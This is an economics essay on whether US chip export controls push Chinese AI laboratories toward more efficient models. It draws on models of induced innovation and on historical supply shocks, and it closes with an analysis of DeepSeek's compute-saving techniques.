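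In this model, scarcity can also shift research toward compute efficiency while reducing the amount of research done on it. Suppose that effective compute and research labour together produce the laboratory's output, and that doubling both doubles the output. Then ρ = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the share of compute in total cost and σ is the elasticity of substitution. For a laboratory that spends 80 percent of its budget on compute, with σ = 0.5, ρ is 0.4. Because σ is below 1, a chip shortage shifts its research toward compute efficiency. But because ρ is also below 1, the laboratory does less research on compute efficiency than it would without the shortage, and that research makes up a larger share of the total only because the laboratory cuts its other research even more. For this laboratory, scarcity would raise A only if σ were below 0.2.

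*Innovation and Climate Change Policy* (Gans 2012) models a close parallel for carbon. A tighter cap on emissions reduces the use of fossil fuel, which weakens the incentive to burn that fuel efficiently. Only technologies that directly reduce carbon pollution are sure to benefit. For a laboratory short of chips, the nearest counterpart to those technologies is a new source of chips. One more unit of compute is worth A × V'(AC), and at a given level of efficiency this value rises whenever C falls, even if ρ is below 1. A shortage therefore gives a more dependable incentive to make chips than to economise on them.

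### The rebound effect

In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient use of coal would lead people to burn more of it. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. When the extra use is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox.

Whether AI follows Jevons's pattern depends on the same ρ. A buyer who pays a price p per unit of compute pays p/A per unit of effective compute, and buys until V'(E) equals p/A. If this effective price falls by 1 percent, the buyer wants 1/ρ percent more effective compute, so 1/ρ is the price elasticity of demand. A 1 percent gain in efficiency lowers the compute needed for a given amount of work by about 1 percent, but the amount of work rises by 1/ρ percent, so total compute use rises if ρ is below 1. Doubling efficiency leads buyers to use twice as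 much compute if ρ = 0.5, and 21 percent less if ρ = 1.5.

The common claim that efficiency gains only increase the demand for AI chips requires ρ below 1. It is therefore hard to reconcile with another common claim, that a chip shortage speeds up the search for efficiency, which requires ρ above 1.

AI has become much cheaper, and total compute use has certainly risen. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that world AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Demand appears to have grown faster still. Providers measure language model use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the consultancy Bain showing that the cost of tokens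 halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450 percent.

None of this establishes that ρ is below 1, because demand would have grown even at constant prices as models improved and more companies adopted them. To isolate the effect of price, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared prices for the same model on the same day on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy the same open-source model from several providers. They found that a provider whose price was 1 percent lower sold about 1.1 percent more tokens. Some of those customers would have come from rival providers, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower. The researchers concluded that the Jevons paradox was unlikely in the short run, but left open a larger effect over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI.

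Estimates for cloud computing fall in a similar range. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 and more recent estimates of about 0.5 and of 0.63 to 0.94. These estimates cover many kinds of rented computers, not just those used for AI.

More recent data on AI spending are mixed. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reported in November that spending on OpenRouter had stopped growing even though token prices had fallen 13-fold in a year. If spending is flat while prices fall, use must be growing in proportion to the fall in price, which points to an elasticity near 1, although Kedrosky took the flat spending to mean that the elasticity was approaching zero. Among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, spending grew 4.7-fold as token use grew 11.1-fold, according to Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI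 Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips rose in 2026 as token prices fell sharply, so cheaper tokens had not left chips idle.

Taken at face value, elasticities from 0.5 to 1.2 imply a ρ between about 0.8 and 2, a range that includes the threshold. At ρ = 2, the laboratory in the table would raise its efficiency by only 59 percent and recover about a fifth of its loss. If research cost rose in proportion to A, the laboratory would double its efficiency and recover a third of its loss.

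Another problem is that these figures describe customers who pay to use finished models. A laboratory trying to train the best model in the world may value another doubling of effective compute as much as the last, or more. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. A company near the point where more effective compute adds little would not increase its spending this much. If Chinese laboratories have similar ambitions, their ρ for training is probably lower than the customer data suggest, and scarcity is less likely to encourage them.

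### Why a well-run firm cannot gain from a restriction

Even where scarcity encourages an advance, the firm may be worse off. Acemoglu shows this with a version of his model in which competing firms choose their own technology and receive all its benefits and costs. Such a firm already uses the technology that suits it best, so by the envelope theorem a small change in technology barely affects its net output. Losing a unit of an input, however, reduces net output by that input's full marginal product.

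In the compute model, let W(C) be the highest value, after research costs, that the laboratory can reach with compute C. Then

dW/dC = A × V'(AC)

The right side is positive and does not include the change in A, so less compute always lowers W. A large cut also lowers W, because a laboratory that can develop a method with 40 units of compute could also have developed it with 100, and would then have had 60 more units to use it on. Acemoglu applies the same reasoning to Habakkuk's comparison. If the machines that American firms adopted would also have raised net output in Britain, British firms would have bought them too.

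The envelope argument concerns net value, but a government that restricts chips may care more about capability, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory with 100 units of compute could triple its efficiency with a research project that costs 50 million dollars. Its current effective compute of 100 is worth 100 million dollars to it, and 300 would be worth only 130 million, so it does not start the project. Then a control cuts its compute to 40 units, worth 40 million with the old methods. The project would now raise its effective compute to 120, worth 105 million, so the laboratory goes ahead. After research costs, it is left with 55 million, which is 45 million less than before the control, but it has 20 percent more effective compute.

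Scarcity can speed up progress as a whole only if it leads to an efficiency gain that comes in one large step and the laboratory had little use for more effective compute while it still had all its chips. The second condition poorly describes companies racing to build the most capable models.

A restriction can leave its target better off on net only if something was already keeping the target from making the best choice. Acemoglu models two such failures, knowledge spillovers and market power. With knowledge spillovers, firms learn from each other's technology, but no firm counts the benefit to the others when it decides how much to invest. With market power, an inventor with a monopoly collects only part of what the technology is worth to its users. In both cases the industry already has too little technology, so an induced advance is a gain. In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, a minimum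 wage cuts employment by almost half, and the inventor responds by shifting more tasks to machines. Net output rises if the technology is worth enough more to the economy than to the inventor.

That example depends on a technology that replaces workers with machines. A spillover alone would not produce a reversal for technology that makes each chip do more work. The argument against a full offset still applies to a laboratory that ignores the benefit to its rivals, so if research costs rise steadily, every laboratory under the quota ends up with less effective compute. A reversal would also require either a single large breakthrough or a method that replaces compute with something else, such as better data or more careful experimental design.

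### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have had a similar argument about environmental rules since 1991, when Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that strict regulation often makes companies more competitive. He saw pollution as a sign of wasted resources and thought well-designed rules would push firms to find the waste. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three versions. The weak version holds that regulation leads to innovation. The strong version holds that the innovation often more than covers the cost of complying, which corresponds to a reversal. The narrow version holds that flexible rules encourage innovation better than rules that prescribe a method.

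The strong version met the same objection as claims of a backfire, which is that a profit-maximising firm should already have cut waste if doing so is profitable. Porter replied that firms do not always make the best choices, and later economists suggested why. A manager may keep postponing an improvement that costs money now and raises profit later. Managers may also exaggerate the cost of new technology to their superiors and keep the difference. In either case, a rule that forces the change can raise the firm's profit. When there are spillovers between firms, a rule that makes them all invest at once can also move an industry out of a state in which each invests little. Acemoglu accepts only an industry-wide version of the hypothesis, arguing that regulation can make a profit-maximising firm more profitable if it covers the whole industry, but not if it covers that firm alone.

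The evidence supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis better than the strong one. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. The effect can be small. A 1997 study by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, described by Ambec and colleagues, found that when the cost of reducing pollution rose by 1 percent, research spending rose by 0.15 percent and the number of patents did not change significantly. The OECD calls the evidence on the strong version inconclusive.

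In *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?*, Lu and Pless (2025) found that a Chinese environmental regulation from the late 1990s raised productivity by 5 percent on average among regulated firms in less polluting industries. In more polluting industries, where the rule presumably demanded more, productivity did not change relative to unregulated firms. The gains came partly from better technology inside firms, but also from some firms closing and production moving to others. Average productivity among laboratories that survived a chip shortage could mislead in the same way, because it would leave out the laboratories that gave up.

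Porter's argument is harder to apply to chip controls than to pollution rules. A factory that has to cut its emissions keeps its workers and machines, and may find that it was wasting fuel. A laboratory under a chip control loses a productive input from the start, so it gains only if the savings from any waste it discovers exceed that loss.

### Which failures are plausible in Chinese AI

Knowledge spillovers are the most plausible of these failures. DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot AI release models that anyone can download and modify, so other companies receive much of the benefit of their research. Each laboratory therefore probably invests less in efficiency than would be best for the Chinese industry as a whole. A shortage that hit all of them at once might lead them all to do more of this research and learn from one another. But they would need a reason to respond to the shortage,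 and losing chips weakens that reason if ρ is below 1.

Market power looks less likely among companies that sell AI models. Fortune (2026) describes a "brutal pricing war" among DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba, and other Chinese firms. A price war can still lead to too little research, because customers receive most of the benefit when a model becomes cheaper to run. Chip controls do not change who receives that benefit.

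The price war is also evidence against slack management, since a company that wastes compute while its rivals cut prices will lose money. Slack is easier to imagine in companies that had large stocks of chips before the controls and little pressure to use them well, but that would apply at least as much to American laboratories, which have more compute. There is little direct evidence of how much compute Chinese laboratories wasted before October 2022. For the controls to have backfired by reducing slack, that waste would have to have been larger than all the compute the controls have since taken away.

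## What earlier supply shocks and export controls did to innovation

Nobody has good estimates of the elasticities that determine how AI research responds to a shortage of compute. But economists have studied several episodes in which an industry lost much of its supply of an important input or had to pay far more for it. In most, inventors began working on the resulting problem, often within a year or two. There is much weaker evidence that their inventions made up for the loss.

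### Cotton in the American Civil War

In 1860 Britain's cotton mills got 77 percent of their raw cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which was dirtier, had shorter fibres and clung tightly to its small seeds. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2014) uses this shock to test Acemoglu's theory. The test is unusually clean because the scale of the war surprised the trade and the British government hardly intervened in the market.

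Three kinds of machine dealt with the main difficulties of Indian cotton. Gins separated the fibres from the seeds, openers and scutchers loosened and cleaned the compressed cotton, and certain carding machines removed the remaining dirt. Hanlon compared patents on these machines with patents in 19 other categories of preparation and spinning technology from 1855 to 1876. Before the war, the three kinds made up 4 to 6 percent of the patents. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6 percent by 1867. Patents on them roughly tripled relative to the other categories.

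Manufacturers put the new ideas to use quickly. Dobson & Barlow, a large maker of textile machinery, had produced no gins before the war and then went through four designs in about four years. Hanlon also counted the patents whose owners paid to renew them after three years, which fewer than one in five owners did. The number of these more valuable patents rose nearly fourfold, but with only three affected categories, his most conservative statistical test does not rule out chance.

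Inventors worked on the Indian cotton that replaced American cotton rather than on using less American cotton, as Acemoglu's theory predicts when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is above 1. One published estimate of σ is 1.96, and Hanlon's estimates, which are imprecise, are above 5.5. Prices also behaved as the theory predicts for a high σ. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, but by 1863 its relative price had returned to the pre-war level, even though its share of British cotton imports had grown to 74 percent in 1862. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had too small a market to attract much invention, and their relative prices stayed low while they were abundant. This is some of the best evidence for what Acemoglu calls strong equilibrium bias, though Hanlon notes that manufacturers might also have improved their machines by gaining experience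 with Indian cotton.

The measured gain in efficiency was much smaller than the jump in patents. Hanlon estimated from aggregate figures that the mills wasted 22 percent of their Indian cotton in 1862, compared with 9.6 percent of other cotton. By 1866–68, they wasted 15.5–17.9 percent of their Indian cotton. A mill therefore got 82 to 85 kilograms of yarn from 100 kilograms of Indian cotton, up from 78, an increase of 5 to 8 percent. This estimate leaves out other benefits the new machines may have had, such as faster processing.

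Invention made up for only part of the cotton shortage, and probably a small part. The industry's output still fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Production recovered only when the war ended and total cotton imports rebounded.

### Energy prices

Energy prices have risen and fallen over decades, so economists can use them to estimate how much research a price increase attracts. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) studied US patents on energy technologies from 1970 to 1994 and estimated that a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised these technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5 percent. At that rate, doubling energy prices would raise the share by only a little over a quarter. Popp also found that inventors were more productive in fields where earlier patents had proved useful, so the response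 to a high price depended on how much relevant knowledge already existed.

Popp's estimate concerns only the direction of research. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, also examined its pace. They tracked the price, energy use and other characteristics of air conditioners and gas water heaters sold in the United States from 1958 to 1993. Higher energy prices shifted innovation toward energy efficiency for some of these products but not for others. The overall rate of innovation did not depend on energy prices. A sizable part of the improvement in energy efficiency was independent of prices and regulation.

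Philippe Aghion and colleagues reported in 2016 that carmakers facing higher fuel prices did more research on clean technologies, but that firms tended to continue with the kind of research they had done before. Acemoglu calls this state dependence, though it is more commonly known as path dependence. Strong path dependence would let a temporary restriction change technology permanently. It looks weak in Hanlon's data, since patents on machines for Indian cotton remained high for only a year or two after the war.

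### French spinning during the Napoleonic Wars

Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied a case in which the effects did last. During the Napoleonic Wars, France tried to shut out British goods, including machine-spun cotton yarn. Disrupted trade routes protected some French regions from British competition much better than others, for reasons unrelated to the regions' suitability for spinning. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity and still had more of it decades after trade resumed.

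French spinners were adopting machines that British inventors had already developed, so the case shows how a country can catch up, not that a blockade leads to new technology. The spinners had also lost competitors rather than an input, which put them in the position of a Chinese chip designer whose customers can no longer buy from Nvidia. The French weavers who needed yarn were in the position of an AI laboratory that can no longer buy foreign chips. Juhász measured the long-run benefit to spinning regions, and we can infer little from it about how much the weavers lost while they waited for French yarn to improve.

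### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, catalysts, batteries and many other products. China produced 98 percent of the world's mined supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, and prices outside China rose by a factor of 10 to 45, depending on the element. The quotas ended in 2015, after China lost a case at the World Trade Organization.

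Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, compared manufacturing industries that were more and less exposed to the shortage. They measured exposure by how much of each element an industry needed, directly or through its suppliers, and by how hard the element was to replace. They used a language model to find which patents mentioning rare earths described ways to use these elements more efficiently or do without them. Outside China, such patents surged in the exposed industries and grew faster than those industries' patenting overall. As early as 2010, Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and other companies had announced efforts to use less of the elements.

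The exposed industries outside China also increased their exports relative to other industries in the same country. For an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, annual export growth rose by an extra 0.35 percentage points between 2002–2009 and 2010–2018, which adds up to about 3 percent over eight years. China's exposed industries, which still had plentiful rare earths, had no similar rise.

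The rare earths case comes closest to a reversal, and it fits the theory well. Alfaro and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between rare earths and labour was well below 1 in many industries, and inventors worked on getting more from the scarce input. In cotton, where σ was high, they worked on the substitute instead.

But the reversal concerns only the exposed industries relative to others, and the economy as a whole may still have lost. Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade to estimate the overall effect. In the latest version, they report that the technological response fully offsets the welfare losses from the restrictions, with no net gain. The model does not independently test this result, because they set the strength of the spillovers between innovators to make it reproduce the response they had found in the patent data. The export comparison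 also includes three years in which the quotas no longer applied.

New sources of supply developed more slowly than new ways of using rare earths. A processing plant in Malaysia began production in 2013. The main American mine was operating again by 2015, but it soon shut down when its owner went bankrupt and did not reopen until 2018. When replacing a missing input requires new mines or factories, users may have to adapt for years before new supply arrives.

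### The 2007 China Rule

The closest precedent for the chip controls is a US rule known as the China Military Catch-All Rule, which BIS issued on 19 June 2007. It required exporters to obtain a licence for certain products with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the products were for military use in China. Sales to civilian customers remained legal, but many exporters could not tell which Chinese companies had links to the military, so they avoided any sale that might expose them to penalties.

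*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese importers of products that BIS controlled with importers of products it considered controlling but dropped. The draft rule of July 2006 covered 77 categories of goods in the international customs code. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 of them, including gear-cutting machines, multimeters and optical instruments for inspecting semiconductor wafers. It controlled the other 59, including jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, lasers and optical fibre. Officials had at first considered all 77 sensitive enough to control, so importers of the 18 dropped products are a better comparison group than Chinese firms in general.

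The treated firms had imported at least one controlled product before 2007. The comparison firms had imported dropped products but no controlled ones. The researchers followed about 10,000 firms until 2013 and measured how much more each outcome changed after 2007 in the treated firms than in the comparison firms. They adjusted for local conditions in each year and for each firm's earlier growth, research and patenting.

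| Outcome | Change in treated firms relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States, by value | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
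| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

The rule clearly restricted supply, and other foreign sellers did not fill the gap. The firms then did more research, both on the products they had lost access to and in unrelated fields. The increases began soon after 2007 and mostly lasted until 2013. The number of patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, which suggests that the firms were not just filing copies of foreign technology.

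Private firms accounted for most of the response. The sample contained too few state-owned firms to tell whether they behaved differently, although a difference would matter in a country whose government directs much of its industry. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* draws on lessons from the Soviet Union and argues that innovation in a restricted country depends more on how its economy is organised than on the trade restrictions.

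Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods. Compared with suppliers of the dropped goods, their patent applications related to controlled products rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The typical supplier had filed about 0.02 such applications a year, and the increase was about 0.07, or one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. Their R&D spending and total patenting did not rise significantly, so the result is better evidence that suppliers redirected their research than that they expanded it.

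The supplier result has a further problem. The tax invoices that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that the same relationships existed years earlier. A company that won its customers by developing a replacement for a controlled product in 2009 would appear in the data as a supplier that the rule had induced to innovate. Companies that tried this and failed would be less likely to appear at all.

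### How firm the numbers are

When BIS chose which 18 products to drop, it considered their military importance, the size of US exports and whether China could buy them elsewhere. Beijing might have had its own reasons to fund research on militarily important products, which could have raised patenting even without the rule. The two groups' R&D and patenting had followed similar paths before 2007, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it.

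When the researchers matched each treated firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research history, every measure of patenting still rose, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. They also tried a method that required complete records and so used only about a third of the observations. In that check, the increases in R&D spending and related patents remained significant, but the increase in total patents did not.

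The exact percentages also depend on how the researchers handled zeros. Many firms report no R&D and file no patents, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works at zero. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) shows that if a policy moves some firms from zero to a positive amount, estimates of this kind change with the unit of measurement. In one published study, measuring the outcome in units a hundred times smaller, like cents instead of dollars, raised the estimated effect from 0.038 to 0.082.

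The China Rule raised the share of firms with any R&D spending by 3.6 percentage points. The estimated increase in R&D spending is 49.1 percent, but the same data would give roughly 90 percent if spending were expressed in units a thousand times smaller. The evidence that R&D rose does not depend on the choice of unit, though 49.1 percent is not a precise measure of how much R&D a control induces.

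Other research on US measures against China has found less uniform effects. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found that US tariffs on Chinese exports reduced Chinese firms' R&D spending by 15.4 percent, and that sanctions had no significant effect on innovation in the years it covered. The effect of the tariffs is easy to explain, because a firm that loses customers abroad has a smaller market for its inventions. The finding on sanctions is harder to reconcile with the China Rule study. Firms may take longer to respond to sanctions than the 2024 study allowed, although the importers in 2007 reacted quickly.

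### Research as a cost

The firms that lost controlled imports did more research, but their sales and capital fell slightly relative to the comparison firms. Their profits, employment and purchases of materials did not change significantly. If the rule had forced them to discover profitable improvements they had overlooked, as the strong version of the Porter hypothesis predicts, their sales or profits should have risen by 2013.

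R&D spending can rise because a restriction has made a firm worse off. Suppose a manufacturer used to buy an American lathe for $1 million. Under the control, it spends $3 million developing its own, which works more slowly, and files two patents. By the study's measures, the firm has become more innovative, but it has spent three times as much on a worse tool. It may recover the money later if it sells the lathe to others or improves it beyond the American model. The study ends too early to show how often that happened, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the patents led to lasting productivity gains.

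*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) found a similar pattern across more technologies. As US and Chinese technologies became less connected, Chinese firms patented more but earned less profit, which the researchers call "reinventing the wheel". US sanctions harmed the Chinese firms they targeted and those firms' customers, while suppliers became more productive and produced more original inventions. French spinners likewise benefited when weavers lost access to British yarn. If chips follow the same pattern, China's chip designers could gain from the controls while its AI laboratories lose.

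Government support can also hide the cost of a restriction. Liu and colleagues cite research by Dzhamilya Nigmatulina on Russian firms sanctioned after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. The sanctioned firms did better than others, but only because the government subsidised them, so taxpayers and other firms bore the cost.

Another limit of all these comparisons between firms is that they measure only relative changes. Suppose a treated firm and a comparison firm each employ ten inventors, and the treated firm hires one away from the other. It now has eleven and the comparison firm nine, a difference of 22 percent, although the country has the same number of inventors as before. If treated firms in China recruited this way, the study would overstate the effect on national innovation. If comparison firms did more research because they feared that BIS would control their imports next, the study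 would understate it. The 41.3 percent rise in patents and the 49.1 percent rise in R&D spending are therefore not estimates of the rule's effect on Chinese innovation as a whole.

### What patents can measure

Patents have dates and technical categories, so researchers can use them to track changes in the direction of invention. They are much less useful for measuring how far a technology has advanced. In the cotton case, relevant patents rose threefold while the yarn produced from each kilogram of Indian cotton rose by 5 to 8 percent. The ratio could be very different in another industry, but this case shows that growth in patents can far exceed growth in capability.

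Patent counts also reflect decisions about whether to file. A firm may patent an idea it would once have kept secret because it wants a subsidy or expects to sell to new customers. The main Chinese figures include both invention patents and utility patents, which protect smaller technical improvements. Firms that had patented before 2007 increased their patenting more than firms that had not. This may be because firms have to learn how to file, in which case patent counts would understate innovation among newcomers.

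Patent data measure innovation in AI especially poorly because laboratories publish many of their best methods as papers or code and keep others secret. A count of Chinese AI patents since October 2022 could miss a major improvement in training while including hundreds of minor applications. Direct measures, such as the compute a laboratory needs to reach a given level of performance, are closer to what a restriction is meant to affect.

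In *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, Blanding and Wen (2026) use the China Rule study, which Wen helped carry out, to warn policymakers that export controls may backfire. The study supports that warning if "backfire" means that controls lead their targets to do more research. It does not show that controls had the opposite of their intended effect, because the researchers did not measure how good the targets' technology became.

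### How frontier chips differ from these cases

British mills could replace American cotton with a similar fibre they already used, and the main problem left was cleaning it. Rare earths have some substitutes, but these are usually worse. Makers of electric vehicles can replace rare earth magnets with ferrite ones if they accept about 30 percent more weight. A laboratory that loses access to the best foreign chips can likewise use weaker foreign chips or Chinese ones. These perform the same kinds of calculation, but the laboratory needs more of them and has to adapt its software.

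The cotton case is therefore the better guide to competition between foreign and domestic chips, where one can replace the other and σ is probably high. If researchers and data can replace only a little compute, the rare earth case is more relevant to compute as a whole. Together, the cases suggest that a chip shortage should lead to research on adapting AI software to domestic chips and on getting more from every chip.

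Both groups of inventors were also among the best in their fields before the shocks. British machine makers supplied textile mills around the world, and Japanese and European manufacturers had long experience with rare earth magnets and catalysts. Chinese engineers are much closer to the frontier in AI methods than in chip manufacturing, so these precedents give more reason to expect progress in efficient algorithms than in domestic chips.

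The French spinners and many Chinese firms in 2007 were further behind, but they were trying to match fairly mature products. Advanced chips keep improving while others try to copy them. If the best foreign chips double in performance every two years, a Chinese manufacturer that takes six years to match today's best chip will then be behind by a factor of eight. That would have been a success by the standard of 2007, when a good lathe remained good for many years, but the manufacturer's customers would still be at a large disadvantage.

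The earlier restrictions also left the tools for making a substitute largely available. British engineers were free to build new gins, and Toyota and Hitachi could still buy laboratory equipment under China's rare earth quotas. Britain had banned the export of cotton machinery since 1774, but smugglers and emigrating mechanics had already brought the technology to France, where skilled workshops could copy it. The 2007 rule covered many machine tools that manufacturers could have used to make other controlled goods, but it applied only when the exporter had reason to suspect a military use.

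The chip controls go further because they also cover chipmaking equipment, which is much harder to copy than a spinning machine. A Chinese chipmaker may have to develop its own tools before it can develop a competitive chip.

These restrictions have had gaps, however. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose in response to US measures that other countries had not adopted. Buying this equipment helps China produce the chips it can no longer buy, and reduces its chipmakers' need to invent their own.

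## Making AI models with less compute: the Chinese laboratories

The best-known evidence that chip controls backfire comes from DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American models. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 with surprisingly little compute. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Nine days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation" and called China's efficient training methods a direct result of the controls.

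Later versions of the claim are more cautious. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that technical commentators attributed R1's low cost partly to ingenuity under the controls and partly to its design and training method. DeepSeek has published enough detail to show that its techniques save compute, but it is harder to determine whether DeepSeek developed them because of the controls.

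### How DeepSeek's techniques save compute

A language model such as V3 is a stack of layers, most of which have two parts. The attention part lets each token use information from the tokens before it, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Both parts use parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A conventional, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token.

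A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic per token. It divides the feed-forward part of the model into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, a router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its predecessor, V2, used 21 billion out of 236 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the computation needed to train V3 at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. But a mixture of experts needs enough memory for all the experts, and the chips that hold them must constantly send tokens to one another.

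Latent attention saves memory when the model is running. To avoid repeating earlier calculations, a model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token it has processed. This cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip must read it again for each new token. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in V2, stores one much shorter set of numbers, from which the model can recover the information in the keys and values. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 gigabytes instead of 66, so the same chips can serve more users.

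V3 also saves compute by using shorter numbers. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers halves the memory they occupy and can in theory double the speed of the calculations. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value can cause the chip to round away much of the detail in the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two remedies. The engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so an extreme value affected only its own group. They also moved running totals to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals, because the 8-bit circuits had produced errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the result with 16-bit numbers.

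Overlapping communication with computation saves waiting time. In V3, sending tokens between experts on different servers took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches of data into the chain of chips from both ends, so that a chip can calculate with one batch while it sends or receives another. Almost all of the communication took place during calculation as a result. DualPipe required a second copy of the parameters in memory, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle traffic.

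DeepSeek added sparse attention a year later, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes four times the computation. V3.2 first uses a small network to score the earlier tokens, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores, or 1.6 percent of them at the end of a 128,000-token text. The scoring computation still quadruples when the text doubles, but it takes far less arithmetic than full attention. DeepSeek added the technique by further training an existing model, and found no substantial loss of quality.

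### Which techniques respond to the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2022 rule. The H800 is as fast as the unrestricted H100 at the low-precision arithmetic used to train AI models, but the links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. If restricting an input steers research toward using less of it, DeepSeek should have looked for methods that need less communication between chips.

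Tensor parallelism, a common training method, splits each large calculation across several chips, which then have to exchange results very quickly. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, report that the company avoided it in training because the H800's links between chips were too slow. DeepSeek's other techniques have a weaker connection to those links, or none.

| Technique | What it mainly saves | Connection to the H800's slower links |
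|---|---|---|
| Training without tensor parallelism | Traffic within a server | Direct |
| Overlapping communication with computation | Waiting time | Partial, since much of the traffic runs between servers |
| Sending each token to at most four servers | Traffic between servers | Weak |
| 8-bit training | Calculation time and memory | Weak, although it also halves some traffic |
| Latent attention | Memory | None |
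| Sparse attention | Calculation on long texts | None |
| Mixture of experts | Calculation per token | None, and it adds traffic |

DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token reduces traffic on the network between servers. The export rule had not slowed that network, so the limit does not seem to be a response to the rule. DeepSeek sends a token once to each server and then passes it along the faster links inside the server. Those links are about four times as fast as the network on the H800 and would be about nine times as fast on an H100, so the method would have made at least as much sense with that chip.

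DeepSeek's use of mixture of experts goes against the prediction. A laboratory concerned only with slow links between chips would have built a dense model, but DeepSeek accepted much more communication to save arithmetic, even though the H800 does arithmetic at full speed.

Techniques that save resources generally could still be a response to the controls if DeepSeek had too few chips. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips but that, "due to policy and regulatory constraints", they deployed just over two thousand. This is direct testimony that policy limited DeepSeek's compute. However, a shortage of money would also be a reason to adopt every technique in the table.

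DeepSeek may have almost fully offset its slower links. If V3's chips rarely waited for data, faster links would have helped them little. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next major model, advises chip designers not to keep adding bandwidth. It calculates that each gigabyte a second of link speed can support about 6 trillion operations a second, and that bandwidth beyond this ratio brings diminishing returns. In the terms adapted from Acemoglu, overlapping is strongly bandwidth-saving, because it lowers the value of another unit of bandwidth. But DeepSeek's success with slower links does not show that it could make up for having fewer chips.

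### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's full training run for V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. The main stage, training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those and lasted less than two months on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek estimated the total cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour.

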